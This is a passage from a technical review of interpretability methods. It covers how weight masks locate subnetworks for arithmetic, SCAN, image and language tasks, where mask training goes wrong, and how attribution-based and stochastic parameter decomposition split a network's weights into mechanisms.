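| All but the addition mask | 13 | 69 |
| Multiplication mask | 1 | 100 |
| All but the multiplication mask | 20 | 17 |
| *$a+b$, then $c+d$* | | |
| Mask for $a+b$ | 100 | 1 |
| All but the mask for $a+b$ | 20 | 94 |
| Mask for $c+d$ | 1 | 100 |
| All but the mask for $c+d$ | 92 | 21 |

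Each of the four masks keeps enough weights to perform its own operation, but not the other one. The removal tests are more informative. Without the weights for $a+b$, the network still computes $c+d$ almost perfectly, so it learned addition twice. Addition and multiplication are harder to separate. The network still multiplies fairly well without addition's weights, but removing multiplication's weights, which are 3.8 times as numerous, ruins both operations. In the LSTM, removing either set ruins both.

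Csordás and colleagues conclude that networks specialise but do not reuse weights for the same operation, and that weight sharing follows the location of the inputs and outputs more than the similarity of the operations. The finding about reuse is better supported. To check that their method could detect reuse, they copied the input and output weights used for one addition over those used for the other, which made the two indistinguishable in the hidden layers. The two masks then overlapped almost completely in those layers.

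In a follow-up experiment, they inverted the masks in the hidden layers only and left the input and output layers complete. The network then scored around 90% on both additions, including the one whose hidden weights they had removed. They suggest that the network contains several subnetworks that can each do the sum. Whether a set of hidden weights looked necessary in the removal test therefore depended on what they had done to the surrounding layers.

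Csordás and colleagues also applied the method to SCAN, a dataset of commands such as "jump twice" that a network has to turn into a sequence of moves. They trained an LSTM and a transformer on all kinds of command, then trained masks on restricted sets, including one in which "jump" never appears in combination with other words. The masked networks did badly on the missing combinations, although the restricted set contained enough information to work out every rule. In the LSTM, the mask had removed almost half of the output weights for the jump move. Csordás and colleagues infer that the networks had stored separate weights for particular combinations and had not learned general rules. But the penalty favours the smallest subnetwork that handles the restricted set. If a network contained both a general rule and a shortcut that needed fewer weights, the mask could keep the shortcut and remove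 the rule. The result is therefore better evidence about which weights suffice for the restricted set than about how the full network handles "jump twice".

A similar doubt applies to their experiment on the CIFAR-10 photographs. They trained a mask on nine of the ten categories, and accuracy on the tenth fell by 40% to 60% while accuracy on the others hardly changed. Without the weights specific to aeroplanes, the network labelled aeroplanes as birds or ships, which also tend to appear against blue. However, mask training penalised any shift towards the "aeroplane" label, so gradient descent was pushed to remove weights that favour aeroplanes as well as idle weights.

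### Subroutines inside a single task

In those arithmetic tasks, the network received separate examples of each operation. In *Break It Down*, Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) looked for parts of a task that a network had seen only in combination. They trained image classifiers to pick the odd one out of four pictures, where the other three followed a rule such as "one shape is inside the other and touches it". A network could solve this with two subroutines, one detecting "inside" and one detecting "contact", or by matching each picture to a stored template. They also gave BERT-Small, a four-layer version of BERT, similar puzzles about grammatical agreement.

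For each subroutine, they trained a mask on a puzzle in which only that subroutine mattered. They then tested the subnetwork alone and the network without it, comparing each one's accuracy on puzzles that depend on the target subroutine with its accuracy on puzzles that depend on the other. If the network has separable subroutines, the subnetwork should do better on the target, and the rest of the network should do better on the other.

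Tested alone, the subnetwork did significantly better on its target subroutine in all 16 combinations of network, task and subroutine, but the difference after removing it from the network was significant in only 8. In a ResNet-50 trained on a rule about contact and the number of shapes, for example, removing the "contact" subnetwork had the predicted effect, but removing the "number" subnetwork did not.

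Lepori and colleagues repeated the procedure on networks with random weights, and the results show why the removal test is needed. Masks on random networks also produced subnetworks that performed the target subroutine and not the other. For ResNet-50, the sufficiency results from trained and random networks did not differ significantly in any of six cases. The removal results differed significantly in three of those six cases, and in all four cases for BERT-Small. Removing the subnetwork from a random ResNet-50 reduced performance on both subroutines to chance, and removing it from a random BERT-Small often hurt the non-target subroutine.

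The comparison somewhat favours the trained networks because Lepori and colleagues tuned the settings only on them. For each trained network and subroutine, they tried 24 combinations of learning rate, starting value and range of layers. Among the combinations whose subnetwork reached 90% accuracy, they kept the one with the largest removal effect on validation data. They then used the same settings for the random networks. Even so, a network of random weights passed the sufficiency test about as well as a trained one, which is a serious problem for any study that relies on that test alone.

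### Masking for a hypothesised variable

The same three researchers next changed the mask's training objective in a method called circuit probing (Lepori, Serre and Pavlick, 2023, *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing*). The method starts from a guess that the network computes some intermediate variable, such as whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. It then masks the neurons of a single attention or MLP block and examines only what that block adds to the residual stream. The loss favors masks that make the block's outputs similar for inputs with the same value of the variable and different for inputs with different values. To score the result, the researchers take one output per value as a reference and assign each new input to the value with the nearest reference. This avoids training a classifier, which could learn to compute the variable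 itself.

The first tests of circuit probing used small transformers trained on arithmetic. One computed $a^2 - b^2$ modulo 113, which a network could also calculate as $(a+b)(a-b)$. Circuit probing found $a^2$ and $-b^2$ in the attention block but not $a+b$ or $a-b$, and other methods gave the same result.

A second transformer computed $a^2 + b$, which requires $a^2$ but not $b^2$. Ordinary probes recovered both squares with 100% accuracy. Circuit probing recovered $a^2$ but scored only 54.9% on $b^2$. Chance is 50% because two values of $b$ share each square and the classifier has a reference for only one of them. This control has an advantage over resetting the weights because it keeps the trained network and changes only the variable being probed, to one the network does not need.

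Yet when Lepori and colleagues removed the neurons that the failed search for $b^2$ had selected, the network's accuracy still collapsed. A drop in accuracy after removal is therefore poor evidence by itself that the weights compute the variable in question. Lepori and colleagues rightly treat the removal result as uninterpretable when the subnetwork fails the first test.

A third transformer performed two tasks, one depending on $a$ modulo 29 and $b$ modulo 31, the other on $a$ modulo 29 and $c$ modulo 23. Removing the weights for the shared variable left less than 4% accuracy on both tasks. Removing those for $b$ left 3.2% on the first task and 28.1% on the second, and removing those for $c$ left 48% on the first and 4.8% on the second. This separation was only partial, and it appeared only when the removal was confined to the one weight matrix in which the two sets differed. Amnesic probing,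 which erases from the activations everything a linear classifier could use to read a variable, did not reveal the separation, because it reduced all these scores to below 5%.

They then applied the method to GPT-2 small. After "the keys to the cabinet", the model should give a higher probability to "are" than to "is", and after "the consultants injured", a higher probability to "themselves" than to "herself". In both cases, the search pointed to the attention block of layer 6. Removing the neurons it found made the model much worse at the choice, while removing the same number of other neurons at random did no harm. In GPT-2 medium, they replicated the result for pronouns but found no circuit for verbs. They warn that the method can provide evidence that a computation exists but cannot yet show that one is absent. They also concede that the removed neurons probably do other things.

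### Searching for weights whose removal deletes a fact

All of these masks were trained for sufficiency, and removal was tested afterwards. *Discovering Knowledge-Critical Subnetworks in Pretrained Language Models* (2023) instead makes removal the training objective. It searches for a sparse set of weights whose removal stops a language model from expressing chosen facts. One term of the loss penalises the remaining network for still expressing those facts, and others penalise it for getting worse at other facts or at ordinary language.

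The result is a claim that the removed weights are necessary for the model to state a fact, not that they are sufficient, since nobody would expect a sparse set of weights to state a fact without the rest of the language model. Removal might only block the fact on its way to the output. But when the study fine-tuned the model after the removal on tasks that required the missing knowledge, the model also failed to transfer that knowledge. If the fact had remained intact behind a blocked path, one would expect fine-tuning to reopen the path at least some of the time.

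Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Learnable Privacy Neurons Localization in Language Models*, used a similar objective to remove personal data that GPT-Neo, an open language model, had memorised. They put hard concrete gates on neurons and alternated between a loss that made the personal data less likely and one that preserved ordinary prediction. With the 125-million-parameter model and a set of company emails, accuracy at reproducing personal data fell from 45.8% to 5.6%, while accuracy on other text fell from 55.6% to 52.4%. Removal was less selective with court judgments, where accuracy fell from 31.9% to 18.1% on personal data and from 59.1% to 50.2% on other text. Chen and colleagues describe the model's general performance as unaffected, which is hard to reconcile with that nine-point drop on other text. A removal mask locates a fact only to the extent that it leaves everything else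 intact, so the drop on other text matters as much as the drop on personal data.

### A subnetwork that outperforms the whole network

Kumon and Yanaka also tested an easier sentence pattern than the one their full translation model always got wrong. In training, phrases such as "on the table" modified only direct objects, as in "gave the pen on the table to Liam". In the test sentences, such phrases modified indirect objects, as in "gave the girl in the room a hat". The full model translated 47.0% of these correctly and the subnetwork 91.4%. When the task was to produce a logical form instead of a translation, the figures were 55.3% and 91.2%.

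The subnetwork generalised much better than the full model, but without purely following the general rule that the test was meant to detect. Its success is therefore not fully explained by the idea that the model had learned the rule and other weights were interfering. Kumon and Yanaka tested this explanation by erasing information about syntax from the subnetwork's activations. Erasing either of two kinds of syntactic information reduced accuracy on the easier pattern almost to zero, except in translation when the erased information was about which word depends on which. From their full set of erasure experiments, they conclude that the subnetwork relies on syntax but also on methods that don't use it, which it acquired early in training.

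### How mask training goes wrong

Every one of these results depends on an optimiser finding a good mask, and several things can prevent that.

The result of masking depends most obviously on the penalty for keeping a weight. If the penalty is too low, the mask keeps weights that the task doesn't need, and two masks may seem to share a mechanism when they share only unneeded weights. If it is too high, the mask drops weights that the task needs. Chen and colleagues measured this trade-off on court judgments. They had to remove about 3.5% of the neurons to erase nearly all of the personal data, but accuracy on other text began to fall once they had removed 2%. Csordás and colleagues chose the penalty by training a mask on the full task. They raised the penalty until accuracy dropped, then lowered it until the masked network kept, for example, 95% of its original accuracy. They found that the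 amount of sharing between masks also varied with the size of the network, so they advise drawing conclusions from changes in accuracy rather than counts of shared weights.

The size of a subnetwork is similarly unreliable. In *Break It Down*, the "contact" subnetworks from three ResNet-50s trained on the same rule had about 8.1 million, 1.0 million and 6.1 million weights. Part of this variation comes from the search settings, which allowed masking in more layers of the second network than of the other two.

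Both studies by Lepori and colleagues used continuous sparsification, a method with no randomness that sets the mask to $\sigma(\beta s_i)$. The trainable number $s_i$ starts near zero, and the temperature parameter $\beta$ rises during training, up to 200 in *Break It Down*. When $\beta = 1$, a gate with $s = 0.05$ has a mask value of 0.51, so the weight acts at about half strength. When $\beta = 200$, the same gate has a value of 0.99995. The gradient of the mask with respect to $s$ falls from 0.25 to 0.009 over the same range, and for a gate at $s = 0.1$ it falls to less than a millionth. A gate that is on the wrong side of zero when $\beta$ gets large is therefore likely to stay there. Raising $\beta$ more slowly gives gates more time to switch sides, but training then spends longer on rescaled weights that the final mask won't produce.

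Hard concrete gates can also stop learning. With the usual settings, a gate whose parameter has fallen to −8 is nonzero on only about one draw in 600, and the task loss gives it no gradient on the others. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, had the same problem with values clipped between 0 and 1. They let a small gradient through in the flat regions so that a part that has been switched off can become active again.

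After training, researchers replace soft or random gates with fixed binary ones, so the final network may differ from the one they trained. In continuous sparsification, a gate that finishes at $s = 0.002$ has a mask value of 0.6 at the end of training and 1 once it is fixed. The change can be larger with random gates when a network has spare copies of a connection. Suppose a network needs only one of ten weights, and each has a 30% chance of being kept. At least one is kept in 97% of random draws, so the training loss is low, but rounding the probabilities to 0 or 1 removes all ten. Csordás and colleagues had this problem on SCAN, where rounding deleted the whole connection from the input to the hidden layer of their LSTM. They solved it by shrinking the word vectors to 16 dimensions, which left less room for redundancy. In most of their other networks, the probabilities ended up close to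 0 or 1, so rounding was safe.

Different random seeds can also produce different masks. Agreement between masks is often measured by intersection over union, which is the number of weights that all the masks keep divided by the number that at least one keeps. Csordás and colleagues trained two masks for each of 100 combinations of an image classifier and a pair of categories, and average agreement was 93%. Lepori and colleagues trained three masks for each subroutine of one ResNet-50. Agreement for "inside" was between 96% and 99% in every layer, but for "number" it ranged from 13% to 52% and was below a third in most layers. That is still far more than the roughly 1% expected from three random masks of the same sizes.

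Masks trained from different seeds may differ because the optimiser failed, or because the network has several copies of a mechanism and different seeds found different copies. In the second case, each mask can be good. In either case, no single mask can be called the location of the computation.

Pruning by importance has the same problem. Choenni, Garrette and Shutova (2022), in *Data-Efficient Cross-Lingual Transfer with Language-Specific Subnetworks*, repeatedly removed the least important attention heads from a multilingual BERT to find the heads that matter for parsing each language. The heads that remained varied with the seed, so they ran the procedure four times and kept every head that any run had kept. Stricter rules, such as keeping only the heads common to all four runs, gave worse parsers. More recently, Kumon and Yanaka's masked networks averaged 57% on the harder sentence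 pattern over three runs, with a standard deviation of 18.8 points, although the full model scored zero every time. The standard deviation measures variation in the subnetworks' performance, not in which weights they contained, and the runs differed in more than the mask search.

### One mask, one dataset, one setting

Bushnaq and colleagues, explaining how parameter decomposition differs from masking, describe three further limits of masking that better optimisation would not remove. The first is that masks switch individual weights on or off, but a network's mechanisms need not line up with individual weights, just as they need not line up with individual neurons. If two mechanisms share a weight, a binary mask must either include the whole weight in both or leave it out of one.

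The second limit is that researchers learn a mask for a whole dataset. A mask for addition has to keep every weight that matters for any sum in the data, so it cannot show which of those weights the network uses for 17 + 25. Researchers also have to choose the dataset, so they have to guess the function before looking for it. Lepori and colleagues name this as a limit of *Break It Down* and suggest unsupervised methods as a remedy.

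The third is that the experiments check a mask at only one setting, with all of the discarded weights fully off. Suppose a unit computes $h = x + 5x' - 5x'$, where two earlier units carry the same value $x'$. A mask can discard the last two weights without changing $h$. But if one of them is off and the other is on, or at half strength, $h$ is wrong whenever $x'$ is not zero. The two weights can be removed together but not separately, and a test with both off cannot reveal this. If discarded weights play no part in a computation, removing them partly, or in any combination, should have no effect. Bushnaq and colleagues think it "very unlikely" that learned masks would pass such a test when an adversary chooses the amounts. They infer this from the fact that mask training does not require it, and do not base it on a measurement.

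Csordás and colleagues worried that masking might alter the computation, so they applied their finished masks to about half of each network's layers and left the other layers complete, which restored many of the discarded weights at once. Accuracy fell only slightly for nearly all of the networks. The exception was a large feedforward network trained on the two additions, when only its early layers were masked. Csordás and colleagues suspect that this network had several redundant paths to the answer and that the mask cut some of them partway, so the later layers received incomplete signals. A smaller network trained on the same task did not have this problem. These results are more encouraging than Bushnaq and colleagues' argument would suggest, but restoring whole layers is a much milder test than letting an adversary choose a separate strength for every discarded weight.

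## Attribution-based parameter decomposition, January 2025

In January 2025, Braun and colleagues introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), a method for splitting a whole network's weights into vectors in parameter space. The vectors should add up to the original weights, and any single input should need only a few of them. APD learns the vectors and works out which inputs use each one, so researchers don't have to choose a task beforehand, as they do in a mask search. Braun and colleagues compare it to learning many masks at once, one per vector.

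Unlike a binary mask, APD can divide a weight between pieces. It can split a weight of 3 into 2 in one piece and 1 in another, or 5 in one and −2 in another.

### Mechanisms as vectors in parameter space

A network's parameter vector $\theta^*$ lists all of its weights in one column. A parameter component is another vector of the same length, so a researcher could run the network with the component as its full set of weights.

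Braun and colleagues want each component to be a mechanism, meaning one step of the algorithm the network has learned. They have several reasons for looking for mechanisms in parameter space. Training changes a network by repeatedly adding small vectors to its parameter vector, so it seems natural to look there for what training produced. The vector $\theta^*$ implements everything the network does and the zero vector implements nothing, so vectors in between could implement parts of what it does. A vector can also have entries in any neuron, head or layer, so a mechanism doesn't have to fit inside one of them. For example, if a network has stored the fact that the sky is blue, the relevant weights may be scattered over several layers, but they expect a single vector to implement the fact. Removing that vector should change the output only on inputs that use the fact.

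The method assumes that mechanisms combine by addition, which Braun and colleagues call parameter linearity. The appeal to training doesn't establish this, because each training step mixes changes to all the mechanisms its examples involve. Better support comes from theoretical constructions of networks that compute more functions than they have neurons, because these constructions add the functions' weights together. Braun and colleagues acknowledge that whether trained language models work this way is an empirical question.

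In episode 41 of the AI safety podcast AXRP, Filan raised several objections with Lee Sharkey, who originated the idea of decomposing parameters this way. One was that a component may consist of three times one weight, minus twice another, plus half of a third, which seems strange to call a part. Sharkey replied that researchers shouldn't assume that mechanisms line up with single weights or neurons. If a network's mechanisms do line up with its neurons, the method should discover that from the data.

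### Three criteria and a count of bits

Infinitely many sets of vectors add up to $\theta^*$. Braun and colleagues choose among them by three criteria:

- faithfulness: the components sum to the original weights;
- minimality: as few components as possible reproduce the network's output on each input;
- simplicity: each component involves as little computational machinery as possible, which they measure by adding up the ranks of its matrices.

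A decomposition that treats the whole network as one component is faithful and minimal but not simple. One that treats each weight as a separate component is faithful and simple, but it isn't minimal because most inputs would need a huge number of components.

A layer that copies two inputs, $a$ and $b$, to two outputs shows how the criteria select a split. Its matrix is the identity, and two ways of writing it as a sum of rank-one matrices are

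$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0.5&0.5\\0.5&0.5\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}0.5&-0.5\\-0.5&0.5\end{pmatrix}.$$

If only one of $a$ and $b$ is present at a time, the split into separate inputs needs one component per example and the other split needs two. If the data always have $a = b$ or $a = -b$, the reverse is true. The right decomposition therefore depends on the data as well as the weights. The row $(2, 3)$ from the unit $h = 2a + 3b$ would stay whole in either case, because it already has rank one and no split could reduce the number of components that any input needs.

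The criteria come from the minimum description length principle, according to which the best explanation of some data is the shortest. Suppose somebody has to record which components the network used on an input, and how strongly. With $C$ components, it takes $\log_2 C$ bits to name one. If each rank-one piece of a component takes a further $\alpha$ bits to record its strength, the total for input $x$ is

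$$L_{\text{MDL}}(x) = \sum_{c\ \text{active on}\ x} \left(\log_2 C + \alpha \sum_l \text{rank}(P_{c,l})\right),$$

where $P_{c,l}$ is the part of component $c$ in weight matrix $l$. The first term rewards using few components and the second rewards low rank.

With 1,024 components and $\alpha = 8$, two rank-one pieces that are always active together take 36 bits to describe as separate components and 26 as a single rank-two component, because the description names one component instead of two. Merging two rank-one pieces uses fewer bits on average whenever both are active on more than 44% of the inputs that use either. Raising $\alpha$ raises that threshold, and at $\alpha = 0$ everything merges back into the original network. The researcher has to choose $\alpha$, which sets how finely the method splits the network.

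Apollo Research, the organisation that developed APD, announced the method in a forum post, where a commenter found a weak point in the derivation. The algorithm computes only one strength for each component, so the commenter asked why a rank-two component should take $2\alpha$ bits to describe and not $\alpha$. One of the developers replied that the idea was to record the strength of each rank-one piece separately, but conceded that the method doesn't need those separate numbers. Description length is therefore a good reason to penalise the number of active components, but a weaker reason to penalise their rank. The commenter still thought the rank penalty was a natural measure of simplicity, and one can accept it on that ground alone.

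### The algorithm

APD starts with $C$ random components and trains them while the target network stays frozen. The faithfulness loss is the mean squared difference between the target's $N$ parameters and the sum of the components:

$$L_{\text{faithfulness}} = \frac{1}{N}\left\lVert \theta^* - \sum_{c=1}^{C} P_c \right\rVert^2.$$

To find out which components matter on an input, one could remove them in every possible combination, but there are far too many combinations. Braun and colleagues use gradients instead. The gradient of an output with respect to the weights gives the effect of a small change in each weight, and multiplying it by the entries of $P_c$ and adding up estimates the effect of removing all of $P_c$. With $\nabla_\theta f_o$ as the gradient of output $f_o$, the attribution of component $c$ combines these estimates over all $d$ outputs:

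$$A_c(x) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{o=1}^{d}\bigl(\nabla_\theta f_o \cdot P_c\bigr)^2}.$$

APD then keeps the $k$ components with the largest attributions, adds them up to get a much sparser set of weights $\kappa(x)$, and runs the network again with those. The minimality loss is the difference between the two outputs,

$$L_{\text{minimality}} = D\bigl(f(x,\theta^*),\, f(x,\kappa(x))\bigr),$$

where $D$ can be squared error or KL divergence.

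With $k = 1$, consider how the copying layer handles the input $a = 1$, $b = 0$. Under the split into separate inputs, the two attributions are 0.71 and 0, and the component with the larger attribution gives the correct output, $(1, 0)$, on its own. Under the other split, both attributions are 0.5, and either component alone gives a wrong output, such as $(0.5, 0.5)$. Gradient descent then changes the selected component so that its output alone is closer to the correct one, and the faithfulness loss makes the other components offset this change.

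In practice, the method fixes the total number of active components across a batch of inputs, so one input can use three components and another none.

Like the L0 norm, rank has no useful gradient. In the simplicity loss, Braun and colleagues therefore replace it with a sum over the singular values $\lambda_{c,l,m}$ of each matrix in the active components,

$$L_{\text{simplicity}} = \sum_{c\ \text{active}}\ \sum_{l,m} |\lambda_{c,l,m}|^p,$$

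which is a power of the Schatten norm. They set $p$ to 0.9 in most experiments. Two matrices with singular values $(1, 1)$ and $(2, 0)$ then cost 2 and 1.87, so the matrix of lower rank is cheaper. To avoid a singular value decomposition at every training step, they store each matrix as a sum of outer products $UV^\top$ and use the length of $U$ times the length of $V$ in place of the singular value.

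The full objective is a weighted sum of the three losses. For the models with MLP layers, it also includes a term that matches activations inside the network. The biases (the constants added in each layer) stay together as one component that is always active.

### Components that are not really inactive

Filan asked why APD minimises the number of components used on each input rather than the total number. He pointed out that components 1, 3 and 5 might be used for one input and 2, 4 and 6 for another, even if the network does the same computation on both. Sharkey answered that when two components share a computation, one usually has a slightly larger attribution, so training will strengthen it until it does the whole computation alone.

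This is what usually happens in training, but the losses don't guarantee it. Suppose a network has one weight, equal to 2, and the decomposition splits it into 2, 2, −1 and −1. The parts sum to 2, and either of the first two gives the correct output alone. None of the three losses would penalise this split more than leaving the weight whole, although two of the parts are duplicates and the other two only correct the total. Braun and colleagues describe a more alarming version, in which every component is a specialist network unrelated to the target, plus a small share of the correction needed to make the components sum to the target's weights.

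They exclude such cases with a stricter definition. A component is inactive on an input only if researchers can turn it down by any amount, in any combination with the other inactive components, without changing the output. Removing just one of the −1s gives a weight of 3, so the duplicated split fails.

The definition is also relevant to whether a mask finds a computation already in the network or creates a new one. Apollo Research planned to replace gradient attributions with trained masks, and a commenter worried that these would find mechanisms the network doesn't have. A developer answered that a mask can't do any of the computing if the output must stay the same whether the discarded parts are present, absent or partly removed. This is a good answer for a method that enforces that condition, but APD only estimates it through attributions, and its minimality loss is computed with all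 the discarded components fully off. Filan suggested also training the discarded components to matter less. Sharkey didn't recall trying that, though the team had tried a variant of APD that penalises all attributions, which is closer to Filan's suggestion.

Braun and colleagues' argument that APD avoids feature splitting depends on the same condition. A transcoder with more capacity can approximate a layer's linear map using more features, each active on fewer inputs. They argue that adding such components in APD would keep the components from summing to the original weights, so a single component is the best solution if the inputs use all the map's dimensions. But the duplicated weight shows that a decomposition with surplus components can still have the right sum if other components cancel them, and only the stricter definition of inactivity rules this out.

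### Five features in two dimensions

The first test was the toy model of superposition from Elhage, Hume and colleagues, which computes

$$\hat{x} = \text{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b).$$

Here $W$ maps five features to two hidden dimensions, and each feature was present in 5% of the inputs.

Braun and colleagues argue that the mechanisms of this network are the columns of $W$, each taken as a matrix that is zero everywhere else. Suppose the columns have length 1 and point to the corners of a regular pentagon, and every bias is −0.31. If only the first feature is present, with value 1, then $W^\top W x$ is $(1,\ 0.31,\ -0.81,\ -0.81,\ 0.31)$. Adding the biases and applying the ReLU gives $(0.69, 0, 0, 0, 0)$. Setting the other four columns of $W$ to zero gives $(1, 0, 0, 0, 0)$ before the biases are added, and the same output afterward. So an input with one feature needs only that feature's column.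 The five single-column matrices sum to $W$, and each has rank one. Singular value decomposition cannot recover them because it returns at most two pieces.

APD found five components that closely matched the columns in direction but were too short. Braun and colleagues paired each column with the component that pointed most nearly the same way. The cosine of the angle between them averaged 0.998, or about four degrees, and the components averaged 0.893 of the length of the columns. With 40 features in 10 dimensions, the cosine was 0.996 and the length ratio 0.935.

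The components still summed to $W$, so the missing tenth of each column must be in other components. Braun and colleagues suspect that two of the losses conflict. The simplicity penalty falls when an active component gets smaller, while the minimality loss falls when each component reproduces the interference between features, which it can do by including small amounts of the other columns.

The smaller model was harder to decompose. To decompose it, the researchers had to take the attributions from the sum of the components instead of the target network, a change that didn't help anywhere else. Sharkey explained that five vectors moving in a plane get in each other's way during training, whereas vectors in ten dimensions have more room.

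### A hundred functions with fifty neurons

The next model performs more computations than it has neurons. It takes 100 inputs, each of which is zero 99% of the time and otherwise lies between −1 and 1, and learns to output $x_i + \text{ReLU}(x_i)$ for each. A fixed random matrix writes the inputs into a residual stream of 1,000 dimensions, and its transpose reads the outputs from the stream. The stream already carries the $x_i$ term, so the model's one MLP layer has to compute 100 ReLU functions with 50 neurons.

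The trained network spread each function over several neurons and used each neuron for several functions. This gave it a lower error than an obvious solution, which gives one neuron to each of 50 functions and ignores the rest. Its outputs were still only approximate. With $x_{42} = 1$, for example, it returned about 1.6 instead of the correct 2. Computation in superposition depends on sparse inputs, and Braun and colleagues couldn't establish that the network's computation does too, so they called it compressed computation.

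The researchers trained 130 components on the two MLP matrices. For each of the 100 functions, they found one component that used much the same neurons as the target network did, though the successor method, SPD, later split the output matrix differently. To test whether the components were separate, they removed half of them at random, while making sure to either keep or remove the ones responsible for the inputs that were present. The output stayed close to the original when those components were kept, but the errors were much larger when they were removed.

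This is some evidence for parameter linearity, since the removals came in many random combinations. The evidence is weaker than the strict definition requires, because every removed component was fully off and nobody searched for the most damaging combination. The errors in the protected runs also fell into two clusters, and the higher cluster came from a flaw in the decomposition. Some components carried part of a second function, so removing one of them did damage whenever the input for that second function was present.

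A third model performed the same task using two layers of 25 neurons each. APD again found components for single functions, with weights in both layers. The results were somewhat worse, with more components covering two functions. Still, methods that work on one matrix at a time cannot directly find a component that spans two layers.

The method had more trouble with a network that Braun and colleagues wrote by hand. The network computed four wave-shaped functions, each with its own ten neurons and its own on-off switch. Small changes in the settings made training diverge, even though the separate neurons should have made the network easy to decompose. Braun and colleagues say they cherry-picked the run they published. Even in that run, some components had lost weights to others or gained weights that the target network didn't have, though the four functions were still recognisable.

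Filan thought the toy models tested representation more than mechanism. In both the superposition and compressed computation models, researchers know the right answer because each output corresponds to one input, so a method could succeed just by finding one part per feature. Sharkey agreed, and proposed putting a rotation between the two matrices of the superposition model. Every input would then use the whole rotation, and APD should return it as one component alongside the separate columns. He believed the team had tried this but could not remember a result.

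### Why APD stayed with toy models

Each component takes as much memory as the network, so 1,000 components for GPT-2 small would mean storing well over 100 billion numbers. If the number of mechanisms grows in proportion to the number of weights, memory grows with the square of the network's size. Braun and colleagues call this the very worst case and expect low-rank components to need much less memory. The attributions also take a lot of computation, because each output needs its own backward pass. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would need 50,000 backward passes for every prediction, although sampling techniques might reduce this to one.

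Some components die in training, meaning that no input activates them. Braun and colleagues therefore started with more components than they expected to need, using 50 for 40 features, 130 for the 100 functions in one layer, and 200 for the two-layer version. With a real network, nobody knows how many mechanisms to allow for. Sharkey guessed that the number of components needed would be closer to twice the true number of mechanisms than to a hundred times that number.

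The number of active components, $k$, was hard to choose. In the compressed-computation model, one input is active at a time on average, but some batches contain more, and with $k = 1$ more components learned to perform two functions each. Braun and colleagues therefore used 1.28. Most batches then had more active components than they needed, and APD spread some functions over several components, which also contributed to the shrinkage. In the two-layer model, limiting each component to rank one in every matrix almost completely removed this trade-off, because a rank-one component lacks the capacity for two functions.

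When Filan asked how the team chose $k$, Sharkey said that they knew the correct mechanisms of their toy models and searched for values that produced them. The experiments therefore show that APD can reach the expected decomposition, but not that it would find an unknown one. Filan also asked why a method based on description length couldn't determine $k$ by itself. Sharkey replied that researchers have to decide how much error to allow and how simple the components must be before they can ask how few components are enough.

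Gradient attributions can be badly wrong when a softmax puts nearly all its probability on one option. Suppose an attention head scores two positions 10 and 0, so the first gets 99.995% of the attention. The softmax is almost flat there, and the gradient predicts that removing the weights behind the score of 10 would lower that share by about 0.05 percentage points. Removing them actually makes both scores 0 and lowers the share to 50%. APD would treat those weights as unimportant. People in the forum discussion disagreed about how often this happens. One commenter had found gradient attributions nearly identical to the effects of real ablations, especially with a refinement that averages gradients along a path, and a developer reported little difference in early tests, mostly on the hand-written network. None of APD's toy models contains attention, so its experiments can't show how often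 attention heads cause this error.

APD also depends on how the architecture divides a network into layers. A mechanism that occupies one rank in each of two matrices counts as more complex than one that performs the same computation in a single matrix, so the simplicity loss discourages the cross-layer components that the method is meant to find.

Filan used a car to illustrate a further difficulty. The steering wheel and the speedometer are both in use whenever the car is moving, so APD would describe them as one component, because combining them adds no rank and leaves one fewer component to name. Sharkey accepted that the data have to include situations in which one mechanism is used without the other. He also thought that APD might return the whole network for a model trained on modular addition, where every mechanism may be active on every input, and he was willing to accept that result.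 This is a large concession because small arithmetic networks are among the few that researchers understand well enough to check a decomposition against.

Bushnaq and colleagues credit APD and its successor with most of the core ideas behind their later decomposition of a language model, but APD was short-lived as a practical tool. Apollo Research called its training "painfully brittle" when announcing the method, and Goodfire, an interpretability company that Sharkey joined, later described it as too sensitive to its settings and too computationally demanding to scale. In the announcement, Apollo also proposed two fixes, replacing the attributions with trained masks and splitting the network into rank-one pieces before grouping them into larger components. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) adopted the trained masks and rank-one pieces, and left the grouping as a separate step.

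## Stochastic parameter decomposition, June 2025

In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey kept APD's goal of splitting a network's weights into components that add up to the original weights, with each input using only a few of them. They aimed to fix three problems that had limited APD to toy models. Its full-size components took too much memory, its gradient attributions could misjudge which components an input used, and researchers had to specify in advance how many components would be active. Their method, SPD, stores the components as rank-one matrices, trains small networks to predict how much of each component an input needs, and tests the predictions by removing components at random.

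### Rank-one subcomponents

SPD splits each weight matrix $W^l$ separately into $C$ rank-one matrices,

$$W^l \approx \sum_{c=1}^{C} U_c^l V_c^{l\top}.$$

Each term is a subcomponent, which reads the direction $V_c^l$ and writes the direction $U_c^l$. In GPT-2 small, the first matrix of an MLP layer has 768 × 3,072 entries, or about 2.4 million. A subcomponent of that matrix needs 768 + 3,072 = 3,840 numbers, so a thousand subcomponents need about 3.8 million, compared with 2.4 billion for a thousand full-size matrices.

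SPD can split a matrix into more subcomponents than the matrix's rank, which allows it to separate features in superposition. It uses the same faithfulness loss as APD to make the subcomponents sum to the original weights. It doesn't need APD's simplicity loss, because every subcomponent already has rank one.

The drawback is that SPD splits a mechanism into several subcomponents if it has rank above one or spans several matrices. Researchers then have to group the subcomponents that the network needs on the same inputs. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey could do this by eye in their toy models, where they already knew the mechanisms, but SPD includes no algorithm for it.

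### Causal importance and random masks

The causal importance of a subcomponent on an input $x$ is a number $g$ from 0 to 1 that says how far the subcomponent must be kept for the output to stay the same. If $g = 0$, one can remove it completely. If $g = 0.95$, one can remove up to 5% of it, and if $g = 1$, it has to stay. SPD turns this number into a mask,

$$m = g + (1 - g)\,r,$$

where $r$ is a random number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The mask can therefore fall anywhere between $g$ and 1. For a subcomponent with $g = 0.6$, a draw of $r = 0.5$ gives a mask of 0.8. Each subcomponent gets its own draw, and the output should stay close to the original for every possible set of draws.

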